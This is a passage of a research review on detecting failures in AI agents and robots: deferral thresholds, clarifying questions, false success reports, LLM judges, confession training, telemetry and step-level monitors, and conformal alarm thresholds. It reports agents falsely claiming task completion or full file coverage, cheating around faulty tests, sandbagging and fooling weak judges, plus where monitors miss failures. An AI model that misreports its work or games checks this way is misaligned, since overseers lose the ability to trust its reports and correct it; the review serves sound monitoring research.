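DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that eight models differed widely in when they handed over decisions. The models made decisions about loans, hotel bookings, online comments and films, with information about how accurate a simple predictor was in similar cases. GPT-5-mini handed over half its decisions only when that accuracy fell to about 53 percent, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91 percent. If a mistake is four times as bad as an unnecessary check, the right threshold is 75 percent, so GPT-5-mini would hand over too few decisions and GPT-5-nano too many. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones. Without an accuracy figure,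 the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 percent of the combinations of model and condition.

GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and asking in 87 percent of cases, up from 65 percent, when it received the cost ratio and had more room to reason. A Qwen model trained to calculate the expected cost got almost every choice right, but only about 84 percent when it wasn't given the accuracy figure, which an operator may not have either.

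Noticing that information is missing is a harder problem. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), annotators removed or obscured three to five essential details in each of 300 coding and database tasks. The agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about those details. Most gaps became apparent only as the agents worked. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11 percent when it had only the task description.

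| Model | Detection rate per gap, database tasks | Precision of questions, database tasks | Detection rate per gap, coding tasks | Precision of questions, coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

Newer models fail far fewer of the benchmark's tasks. In December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77 percent, compared with 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These scores appear to be the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Reference models solved at most 5 percent of the tasks without asking questions, so the leading models must be asking about nearly every gap in most tasks, at least in their best attempt.

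Whether an agent asks questions also depends on the product built around the model. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found that coding products with a built-in tool for asking questions rarely used it by default, partly because some products discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had begun writing code. Stronger instructions and a new question tool raised the share of tasks solved within three attempts from 7 to 53 percent for Codex, but only from 3 to 15 percent for Claude Code. An instruction that helped one product could make another perform worse.

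There is less evidence from real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That suggests the agent has some awareness of difficulty, but Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. The analysis did not measure how many failures or harms the questions prevented.

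### False claims of success

At the end of a run, an agent usually reports whether it has finished the task. Advani calls a report of completion a "false success" when the environment shows that the task is unfinished. Advani tested for false successes on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated email, payment and shopping apps. Each agent wrote "success" or "fail" to a database, and a separate program checked whether the apps were in the state the task required.

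Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they reported a result, so Advani excluded them. Among the remaining runs that failed and reported a result, 1,425 claimed success and 454 reported failure, a false success rate of 75.8 percent. The study used older models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. The customer-service tests described earlier used newer models, and the share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. Its reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

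False success was also rarer on telecom tasks, at 3 percent of failures, than on airline tasks (45 percent) or retail tasks (48 percent). The simulated telecom customer could check the result independently, which may have discouraged false claims, but the telecom tasks differed in other ways too.

According to *Locating Hidden Failures*, 84.1 percent of failed software engineering and computer-use runs ended on a step that annotators marked as correct. A monitor that checked only the last step would miss these failures, because the decisive mistake came earlier.

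More recent models still overstate their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files that fitted within their context windows. It counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of these incomplete reviews, the final report either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file.

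In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that models trying to invent a new training method overstated their results in their write-ups. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of 435 work reports from real coding sessions. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy service was still running the old version. In a separate set of cases where users had challenged a claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The study did not measure any wider harm from the false reports.

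### What "task complete" tells an operator

If failed runs report success almost as often as successful ones, the report says little about which kind of run it was. Let f be the share of runs that fail, q the share of failed runs that report success, and s the share of successful runs that do so. Then:

**chance of failure given "task complete" = f × q / (f × q + (1 − f) × s)**

Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 refund runs fail, and 76 percent of the failed runs report success, as on AppWorld. That gives 38 false reports of success. If all 950 successful runs also report success, the chance that a run reporting success has failed is 38 / 988, or 3.8 percent, compared with 5 percent before the operator reads the report.

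A report of failure is much more informative. In this example, the other 12 failed runs report failure and no successful run does, so every report of failure is correct. The AppWorld results show the same contrast. Of the 2,468 runs that reported a result, 76 percent had failed. The failure rate was 71 percent among runs that reported success and 100 percent among the 454 that reported failure.

The same is true when an agent leaves a problem out of its report. In the file reviews, 68 percent of all runs were incomplete, as were 63 percent of the runs in which the agent reported no gap.

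The calculation depends on how reliably the system reports success when a run succeeds. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), robot-manipulation agents reported success on 88 to 98 percent of their successful attempts. At 88 percent, the shop's figure rises only to 4.3 percent. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), however, a model reached its goal in 399 episodes and failed to report it in 201 of them. If the shop's system reported only half of its successful runs as successes, 7.4 percent of the runs it reported as successful would have failed, which is higher than the failure rate across all runs.

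Some agents report completion whether or not they have succeeded, so the report is little more than a sign that the run has ended. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make tasks harder. Four of the six text-based agents declared completion in 99 to 100 percent of runs, and 54 to 85 percent of those runs had failed. In one run, a forged response from the website indicated that a product return had gone through, and the agent finished without checking the order's status.

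### Checking the report against the record

A common safeguard is to have another language model read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judge models on the customer-service runs with several kinds of instruction, and none distinguished false from real success with an AUROC above 0.65. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They treated confident closing language as evidence of completion, and rated failed runs as more likely to have failed when the agent admitted failure than when it falsely claimed success. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only the agents' actions, they tended to treat longer and more complex sequences as evidence of success.

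A simple classifier based on words and word pairs did much better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on customer-service tasks outside its training data. When it flagged the most suspicious 10 percent of runs, it caught 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent for the best judge. Half of its alarms were correct. Because the AUROC compares runs of different tasks, the classifier may have been recognising difficult tasks rather than false successes. It was also less accurate when moved between airline and retail conversations.

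Newer judges can do better if they check individual claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a coding agent's report with the records of what the agent did. It caught 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims with a precision of 91 percent, and wrongly flagged about 2 percent of accurate claims. When the same model was only asked to look for unfaithful claims, it caught 60 percent with a precision of 79 percent. The judges and the material differ from Advani's, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the newer model. Both kinds of check, like the report itself, come only after the agent has finished.

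### Confessions

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a confession after its answer. The confession lists what the answer was supposed to do, whether it did, and where the model was unsure. The confession received a separate reward based only on its honesty, and admitting a failure didn't reduce the reward for the answer.

The method relies on honesty being the easier way to earn that reward. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, describe a programming task that a model has a 10 percent chance of solving and a 50 percent chance of passing by cheating, so cheating is more likely to earn reward on the task. But once the model has cheated, it can easily point to the evidence, so an honest confession is more likely to satisfy the judge than another deception. In an experiment with a weak judge that the model had learned to fool in its answers,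 the confessions still became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its violations.

Across OpenAI's tests, which were designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, so the detection rate depends on how often the model broke instructions. Confessions would have caught 91 percent of violations if the model broke instructions in half of its answers, and 78 percent if it did so in a fifth. The tests measured violations of instructions, not harm. OpenAI found that most missed violations came from genuine confusion, so confessions are least useful for mistakes the model doesn't know it has made.

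Barak and colleagues also found that training made explicit admissions more common on most tests but less common on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. On that test, the model often admitted submitting wrong answers without admitting why. In many comparisons, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the model's written reasoning, though many of those tests concerned the influence of a hint rather than wrongdoing. The team describes confessions as a way to report misbehaviour after it happens, not to prevent it.

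Agents without this training sometimes disclose problems unprompted, but these disclosures can be hard to interpret. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 44 model versions tasks in which a faulty test conflicted with the instructions. By its corrected estimates, agents mentioned the conflict in their final reports in about 51 percent of runs where they cheated and 83 percent of runs where they didn't. An operator looking for cheating therefore had more reason to suspect reports that left the conflict out.

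Models can also confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four traits, such as inventing citations, on 17.5 to 20 percent of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 0 to 2.5 percent. The questions were about general tendencies, so the rates may not apply to confessions about a particular task. But if the shop's agent falsely confessed on 20 percent of its 950 correct refunds, it would make 190 false confessions. Even if it also confessed to all 50 wrong refunds, only 21 percent of its confessions would be true. With a false confession rate of 2.5 percent, about 68 percent would be true.

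## What do latency, step counts and tool errors reveal during a run?

The software around the model records latency, step counts and tool errors, so this telemetry, unlike the agent's own reports, doesn't depend on the agent noticing its mistakes. Telemetry shows visible breakdowns, such as loops and strings of failed tool calls, often within a step of their start. It rarely shows that an answer is plausible but wrong, and many failed runs end too soon after the first mistake for any monitor to help.

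### What an operator can record from outside

| Signal | What it may mean | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Slow responses | An overloaded server or a stalled tool | The model is writing a long answer |
| Many steps | The agent is lost | The task is hard |
| Tool errors and retries | A service is broken, like the shop's date lookup | The agent finds another way |
| Repeated actions | The agent is stuck in a loop | It is waiting for something to finish |
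| Unparseable output | The agent has lost track of the required format | A retry fixes it |
| Growing context | The agent has had many chances to make a mistake | The task needs a lot of reading |

*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these signals on a team of three agents that planned, searched and ran computations. The agents attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with at most eight planning steps per question. A program issued a warning when the agents repeated an action, stopped finding new information, hit a series of tool errors or used up their budget without making progress.

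Of the 67 runs that ended without a usable answer, 56 triggered at least one warning, a detection rate of 84 percent. The study's counts imply that 27 of the 98 runs with a usable answer also triggered one, which gives a false alarm rate of 28 percent and a precision of 67 percent. In the failed runs with warnings, an average of 58 percent of tokens came after the first warning, so an operator would have had time to step in. The presence of any warning correlated with failure at 0.55, compared with 0.39 for the share of tool calls that returned errors and 0.18 for the number of tool calls.

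In one stalled run, the team searched for the indentation of an Audre Lorde poem, repeated the search, and then kept reopening the same few web pages. Every tool call succeeded, so an error counter would have stayed at zero. In another run, three computations failed, but the team still produced an answer that its evidence supported.

The detection rate somewhat overstates how well loop warnings predict failure, because the system ended some runs for repeating themselves, so the warning and the failure were partly the same event. When a language model checked 30 of the usable answers, it rated only 12 as correct.

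### When a slow response is itself the failure

A car that brakes correctly but too late has still failed. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network…*, give the cost of a delay in metres:

**stopping distance = v² / (2a) + v × L**

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with maximum braking of 7.5 metres per second squared, needs 15 metres to stop if there is no delay between the camera image and the braking command. A delay of 200 milliseconds adds 3 metres.

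Weng and Yun added delays to driving models in a simulator, with 12 runs per setting. At delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the cars completed at least 92 percent of their routes and collided in at most 25 percent of runs. Performance began to drop at around 150 milliseconds, and at 200 milliseconds the cars completed at most 8 percent of their routes and collided in 83 to 100 percent of runs. But at delays of 100 milliseconds or more, the cars also made decisions less often, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of delay and less frequent decisions.

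*DynamicVLA* (2026) isolates delay more cleanly, in a robot that handles moving objects. The robot plans 20 actions at a time and computes the next plan while carrying out the current one. A plan that takes m control steps to compute arrives m steps late, so the robot discards its first m actions. The remaining 20 − m actions must last until the next plan arrives, which takes another m steps:

**20 − m ≥ m, so m can be at most 10**

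The normal delay was about six steps. Task success stayed stable with up to about four more, but beyond that the robot ran out of actions, had to wait, and failed more often. Latency is a leading indicator here if delays build up gradually, because an operator can see them rise from six steps towards ten before success falls. Operators can also calculate the threshold in advance.

Other studies also vary the delay by itself. *VLALagBench* (2026) tests robot models at controlled delays and object speeds, and traces the effect on success to outdated images and idle time. A small model based on those two quantities can predict success at untested delays. *vla.cpp* (2026) also adds an artificial delay to a robot model, but with ten episodes per setting and success near 100 percent, it could easily have missed a small effect.

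Slow progress partway through a computation can also be a leading indicator of a missed deadline. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes methods that compare a computation's progress with intermediate time limits. Suppose a car must detect and track objects within 100 milliseconds, and detection normally takes 60. If detection is still running at 70 milliseconds, the car can switch to a simpler fallback with 30 milliseconds left. But these methods usually assume that engineers know the longest time each stage can take and that only the main processor matters. Neither assumption fits driving software well, since much of it runs on graphics chips.

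Latency also reduces the warning time that other alarms give. *LAVQA* (2025), a framework in which a person helps a self-driving car make decisions, estimates the risk of a collision. In a right-turn scenario, the estimate crossed its high-risk threshold 0.29 seconds late when latency was 100 milliseconds, and 0.75 seconds late at 200 milliseconds. At 300 milliseconds or more, the collision happened before the estimate crossed the threshold.

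### When a slow response may be a hint

No study appears to test response time alone as a warning that a language model agent will fail its task, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026) tested pipelines of several models on programming tasks and found that run time correlated with output length at 0.91 to 0.98 within each set-up, so slow responses were mostly long ones. Response time also depended on the model, since Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote about 244 tokens per second and Claude Opus 5.5 about 115.

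Failed runs aren't reliably slower either. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 took about as long to fail as to succeed, while GPT-5-Nano took longest on the runs it failed. Across models, failed runs took longest on fairly hard tasks and less time on the hardest ones. A time limit that suits one model may therefore be useless for another.

Step counts have the same weakness. Run length predicts failure across tasks, but it is close to chance at predicting which attempts at the same task will fail, as the section on measurement explained. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 coding runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, in which an agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, but when different agents attempted the same task, the failed runs were often shorter.

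Normal response times are also weak evidence that a system is working. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 public incidents documented in sources such as court papers, regulatory filings and engineers' reports. In 53 percent of them, neither error-rate and latency monitoring nor the system's evaluations had flagged the failure. In one of these, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers, and a tribunal held the airline liable. Unlike most of the evidence here, these cases include harm to real people. Public incidents may be more likely than others to have escaped monitoring, so the share could be lower among all failures.

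### A monitor that learns what healthy runs look like

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) combined many weak signals and tested the combination on 2,823 agent runs, 770 of them by live agents using real tools. The agents ran on three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey injected most of the faults, so their onset was known exactly. A run counted as a failure when the agent failed its task.

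The basic monitor turns each step into 43 numbers that describe the text, the model's uncertainty and the action, including whether the tool returned an error. Using only healthy runs, it learns to predict the next step's numbers, and then measures how far off each prediction is:

**surprise = ((actual value − predicted value) / usual prediction error)²**

If the monitor predicts an output of 200 words, the agent writes 440, and predictions are usually off by 80, the surprise is 9. The monitor takes the largest surprise for each of the three kinds of signal and adds it up over time with CUSUM. It raises an alarm when any of the three totals passes a threshold set on healthy runs. Collecting and scoring the numbers takes less than a millisecond per step. Removing the model's uncertainty from the monitor's inputs did not change AUROC, so the monitor also works with providers that hide token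 probabilities. Dubey left response times out of the released version because they depend on the machine.

Dubey plots example runs in which the alarm went off one step after the injected fault, a lead time of minus one step relative to the fault's onset. The alarm shows that the run has already gone wrong, but it can still come before the final answer or an irreversible action.

Detection depended heavily on the type of fault. The ranges below cover up to nine sets of runs, with thresholds chosen to flag about 5 percent of healthy runs.

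| Injected fault | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself | 48–100% |
| Series of tool errors | 17–100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine sets |
| Agent switches to a different goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| Tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

Unlike a loop, a wrong document may change what the agent writes without changing what it does. Adding nine measurements, such as whether a tool's result resembled the query, raised detection of content faults from 27 to 58 percent. The monitor also caught faults in behaviour more often than faults in content in ATBench, a collection of agent runs that other researchers had labelled safe or unsafe. It flagged 51 percent of runs in which the agent used more privileges than it should have, but only 4 percent of runs with inaccurate information.

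The monitor worked poorly on a new model until it was recalibrated. Dubey calibrated it on Qwen2.5 7B, then ran it on Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks and tools. It raised an alarm in 75 percent of healthy runs, and its AUROC fell to 0.527. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, its AUROC was 0.885. An operator whose provider replaces the model would probably need to collect new healthy runs before trusting any alarm. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested the released monitor on SWE-rebench coding runs, where its pooled AUROC stayed between 0.44 and 0.55 for the first thirty steps.

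The monitor also did badly on natural failures. Of 30 runs without injected faults, 11 failed: seven stopped without an answer, three invented a count and one gave an answer that its sources didn't support. The monitor caught one of the three invented counts and ranked the failures no better than chance. Even after recalibration for the more random sampling in these runs, it flagged 36 percent of the healthy ones. Eleven failures are too few for a reliable rate, but the contrast with the injected-fault results suggests that injected faults make the monitor look better than it is. A five-line program that checked whether the last step was empty caught all seven runs that stopped without an answer, with no false alarms.

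### Recomputing the result

For some tasks, software can check the answer directly. Dubey wrote one check that recalculates an agent's stated total from its tool results, and another that confirms the agent made every tool call the task required. Neither needs a threshold or calibration on healthy runs.

| | Recalculating the total | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 60% | 54% |
| Correct runs flagged | 0 of 63 | 11 of 63 (17%) |

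Adding the check for required calls raised the share of failures caught to 96 percent. Dubey had designed the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so a later set of 120 runs, with the checks unchanged, is a fairer test. In that set, recalculation alone caught 54 percent of failures, and both checks together caught 93 percent. The checks flagged none of the 64 correct runs, but with so few runs, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 4.6 percent.

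A third check tests whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return. It runs as soon as the result arrives. It flagged none of the 1,825 healthy runs and 46 percent of the runs with corrupted context. In 215 of the 218 runs it flagged, the alarm came within one step of the onset.

A similar rule requiring a valid purchase date would have saved the shop $240 on Wednesday. Both lookups had failed, so the payment service would have blocked the refund. But direct checks work only where someone can write down what a correct result requires. If the lookup had returned a wrong but plausible date, the rule would have allowed the refund.

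Dubey also tested whether an alarm could help a failed run recover. After a check failed, the software returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step and let it continue. Telling the agent which check had failed recovered 45 percent of 55 failed runs, compared with 16 percent when it simply tried again. Giving it the details of the error, often including the correct total, recovered 36 percent, so the agent could recover when prompted to look again, without being given the answer.

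Across all 120 runs, this repair raised task success from 52 to 73 percent. It added about one model call per run and caused no correct runs to fail. Repair works less well when the tool is broken, because retrying returns the same bad result. An alarm can still end those runs sooner. In one test, looping agents stopped after 10 steps instead of 30.

### Auditing every step

A second language model can also read the run as it happens, though this takes more computation. *AgentForesight*, the step-by-step auditor mentioned earlier, comes with AFTraj-2K, a dataset of 1,158 healthy runs and 1,114 failed ones by teams of agents doing maths, coding and research. Each failed run is labelled with its decisive error, the earliest step at which a correction could have led to success. The researchers planted more than half of these errors, and language models located the others.

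The auditor is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It was first trained on pairs of unfinished runs, one ending just before the decisive error and one just after it, and learned to continue in the first case and raise an alarm in the second. It was then rewarded for naming the right step and the responsible agent.

In the test, the auditor raised 129 alarms, 125 of them in the 163 failed runs, and named the exact step in 97. It therefore located 97 / 163 = 59.5 percent of the errors, and 97 / 129 = 75.2 percent of its alarms were exactly right. Its headline score is the harmonic mean of the two:

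**2 × 0.595 × 0.752 / (0.595 + 0.752) = 0.664**

The best general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 0.466. But an auditor gets credit for naming the right step even if it does so several steps late. The next table shows the timing of each auditor's alarms in failed runs, as shares of its total in those runs.

| Auditor | Before the error | At the error | One turn later | More than one turn later | False alarm rate per healthy run |
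|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | 2% | 40% | 35% | 22% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30% | 48% | 16% | 6% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51% | 39% | 8% | 2% | 86% |

The trained auditor detects failures quickly but almost never warns of them in advance. GPT-4.1 was early about half the time, but it also raised an alarm in 86 percent of healthy runs, so most of its early alarms were probably due to chance.

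The trained auditor took about 1 second per verdict on a high-end chip, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 26 seconds. With two seconds between a payment command and the payment, only the trained auditor could stop it in time, unless the agent had to wait for each verdict.

The researchers used the alarms to return failed runs to the suspected error and try again. This succeeded in 66 percent of runs with the trained auditor and 60 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The comparison did not include a plain retry, which rescued 16 percent of runs in Dubey's tests. It also included only failed runs, so false alarms on successful runs could not affect the results.

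### How little time is left

Dubey also ran the telemetry monitor on AFTraj-2K. Excluding very short runs, the dataset had 771 failures. Of these, 61 percent ended within three steps of onset, and only 53 (6.9 percent) lasted nine steps or more. The monitor detected about half of the 53 and none of the failures that ended within three steps. Overall, it detected 4.8 percent of failures with false alarms capped at 5 percent, about what random alarms would achieve, even though its AUROC was 0.745.

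This limits any monitor that waits for signs of an error. Even a perfect alarm at the onset would have left at most three steps to respond in most of these runs. If each step takes ten seconds, that is half a minute, which is enough for an automatic stop but rarely enough for a person to intervene. The time available also depends on the task. Decisive errors tended to come in the second half of coding runs but early in research runs.

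Predicting failure from an agent's first step can gain time to intervene. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave question-answering agents a search tool that returned either correct pages or misleading ones. A simple classifier predicted wrong answers from features of the agent's first search, such as text length and the number of words shared by the question and the result. Its AUROC was 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B. Without the most obviously wrong search results, the figures fell to 0.75 and 0.76.

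The classifier may mostly have learned to recognise bad search results. When Qwen received one misleading result followed by correct ones, the classifier's AUROC dropped to 0.516, close to chance, because Qwen often recovered. A bad first step is therefore a useful warning only if the tool keeps returning bad results. Qwen also hedged more in runs that failed, but it kept following the misleading evidence.

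If the tool stays broken, switching it off can be better than letting the agent keep using it. On a scale of 0 to 100, Qwen's answers scored 45 with correct search results, 22 with none and 5 with persistently misleading ones. How well the agent can do without the tool limits the benefit of switching it off.

### Errors that persist

Recovery is less common when each step depends on the one before. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, analysed 10,664 runs by nine models on artificial tasks such as keeping account balances or following a hidden chain of links. If every step succeeds independently with probability r, the chance of completing H steps is:

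**chance of success = r^H**

If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it would complete a 16-step task in 44 percent of runs. An exponential curve of this kind was the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Actual success rates fell somewhat faster than the curve predicts because agents rarely recovered from an error. The first mistake tended to come about a third of the way through a run. In long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last.

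*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which a run is less likely to recover the further it strays from the usual route to a solution. Mittal's models are old, and current ones can complete much longer tasks, but a check after each step would still catch a persistent error sooner than a check at the end.

Unparseable output is one of the few signs of trouble that software can detect with certainty, but it appeared in only 21 percent of Mittal's runs. It became more common as tasks grew longer.

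Growing context was a misleading signal of failure. Mittal gave models the same operations with either the full history or a shortened one. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history and by about 0.50 with the shortened one. The number of steps seems to cause the failures, and the context grows along with it. An operator who responds to a long context by cutting it may therefore make the agent fail sooner.

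## How early can monitors catch failures in robots and vehicles?

A robot that has dropped a glass can't go back a step and try again, as a software agent often can, so robot monitors have to raise an alarm before something goes wrong or very soon afterwards. In the few studies that record when a failure began, the better monitors' average alarm times range from just before that moment to about a second after it. The robot studies all measure failed tasks rather than real harm. In the best-documented vehicle case, a fatal crash in 2018, the car's sensors had detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact.

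### What robot monitors read

A policy is the model that turns a robot's camera images into movements. It plans a short sequence of movements, the robot carries out the first few, and the policy plans again. Many recent policies, called vision-language-action models, also take a written instruction.

One warning sign is an unfamiliar camera image. Römer and colleagues' monitor, FIPER, measures unfamiliarity with two small neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output on images from successful runs. Their outputs differ more on unfamiliar images, so FIPER uses the distance between them as its score.

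FIPER also checks whether the planned movements are scattered. It samples many plans for the same moment, divides the space around the robot into cells, and computes the entropy of the gripper positions across those cells. If four of eight plans pass to the left of a cup and four to the right, in two tight groups, the entropy is 1 bit because the policy has two clear options. If the eight plans end up in eight different cells, the entropy is 3 bits. Variance would be a worse measure because two tight groups far apart have a high variance even when both routes work.

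Successive plans can also contradict each other. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that compares the parts of consecutive plans that cover the same moments. A robot can follow a consistent plan without making progress, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to check for progress.

SAFE, a monitor by Gu and colleagues, reads the policy's activations, much like the language model probes described earlier. Later studies often use it for comparison. It needs failed runs for training, whereas FIPER needs only successful ones.

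A robot policy may cope with an unfamiliar image, such as one showing a new tablecloth. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) consider unfamiliar images alone an unreliable sign of failure in large general-purpose policies. They measured how much several copies of a policy disagreed about the next movement, which raised overall detection accuracy by 8 percentage points over existing methods.

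FIPER raises an alarm only when both the image is unfamiliar and the plans are scattered. At its most sensitive setting, this rule caught 91 percent of failures but also flagged 35 percent of successful runs. When either sign was enough for an alarm, FIPER caught every failure but flagged 95 percent of successful runs.

### Turning successful runs into a threshold

Conformal calibration ranks the highest scores of healthy runs, like the threshold method described earlier for repetition loops, but it adds a guaranteed limit on false alarms. In its simplest form it has four steps:

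1. Record N successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Note the highest score, or peak, in each run.
3. Choose the highest acceptable false alarm rate per successful run, α.
4. Sort the peaks from low to high and set the threshold at number k, where **k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up**.

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) calibrated their monitor on 19 successful runs per task, with a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent. That gives k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. If the next successful run resembles those 19, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It triggers a false alarm only if it ranks highest, which has a 1 in 20 (5 percent) chance of happening.

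Nineteen is also the smallest number of runs that can support a 5 percent target. With 18 runs, the formula gives a rank of 19, but there are only 18 peaks to choose from. A 1 percent target requires at least 99 runs.

The method doesn't guarantee any detection rate, because the calculation uses no failed runs. The 5 percent false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 successful runs that an operator might have recorded. The probability that all 19 peaks fall below the level that 10 percent of successful runs exceed is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5 percent. About one operator in seven would therefore have an actual false alarm rate above 10 percent.

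The guarantee depends most on the assumption that new successful runs resemble the old ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability. It fails if the lighting changes, someone moves the camera, or the robot receives objects of a different size.

The assumption held well enough in Huang and colleagues' tests. Their monitor flagged 2 of 80 new successful runs (2.5 percent), both among the 20 runs of one task. When the team trained the monitor with four different random seeds, it flagged an average of 4.7 percent.

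FIPER's tests were harder. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over targets from 1 to 10 percent and compared three kinds of threshold. The first is constant. The second is a band that follows the score's usual rise and fall during a successful run. The third also varies over time but treats each step separately, so it gives no guarantee for the run as a whole.

| FIPER's threshold | Limit on false alarms | Detection rate | False alarm rate per successful run | Average time of alarm, as a share of the maximum run length |
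|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Band | Yes | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Step by step | No | 91% | 35% | 30% |

Even the thresholds with a guarantee gave false alarm rates above the loosest target of 10 percent. This is most likely because the team had deliberately changed block sizes, target positions and ropes in many of the test runs, so even the successful ones differed from the calibration runs. The team also calibrated FIPER on the same runs that had trained its image networks, which the proof does not strictly allow. For the two real-world tasks it had only ten such runs, too few to guarantee a rate below 1 in 11, or 9.1 percent.

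FIPER achieved its best overall score at the most sensitive threshold, but an operator using that threshold should expect to interrupt about a third of successful runs.

### A monitor that keeps learning

After a robot is deployed, its surroundings change and its developer may update its policy. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, built a monitor that adjusts after every run, with whether the run succeeded as its only feedback. The monitor passes the policy's activations through a small fixed network and recalculates only the weights of the last layer.

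The threshold follows a separate rule. After each successful run it changes by:

**change = 0.05 × (F − 0.1), where F is 1 if the monitor raised a false alarm and 0 if it did not**

A false alarm therefore raises the threshold by 0.045, and a successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when one in ten successful runs triggers a false alarm, which is the 10 percent target. Failed runs don't change the threshold. When the team updated it after every run, correct alarms raised it too, and the detection rate on one set of tasks fell from 94 to 29 percent.

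This rule's guarantee holds even if new runs don't resemble old ones, but it becomes useful only after many successful runs. After n successful runs, the overall false alarm rate is within 21/n of the target, which is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes but 21 points after 100.

The team tested the monitor on simulated household tasks, with changes in lighting, object colours, camera position and wear. The early alarms in the table come from a set of ten long tasks.

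| | Streaming monitor | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate per successful run, across sets of tasks | 8–9% | 8–23% (SAFE with a fixed band) |
| Failed runs with an alarm before the task's shortest success | 48% | 39% (same monitor without relearning) |
| Successful runs with a false alarm by that time | 7.3% | 9.0% (same monitor without relearning) |

When lighting and objects changed together, the streaming monitor's false alarm rate rose to between 19 and 37 percent. The robot failed in 45 to 78 percent of those runs, which probably left too few successes to correct the threshold quickly.

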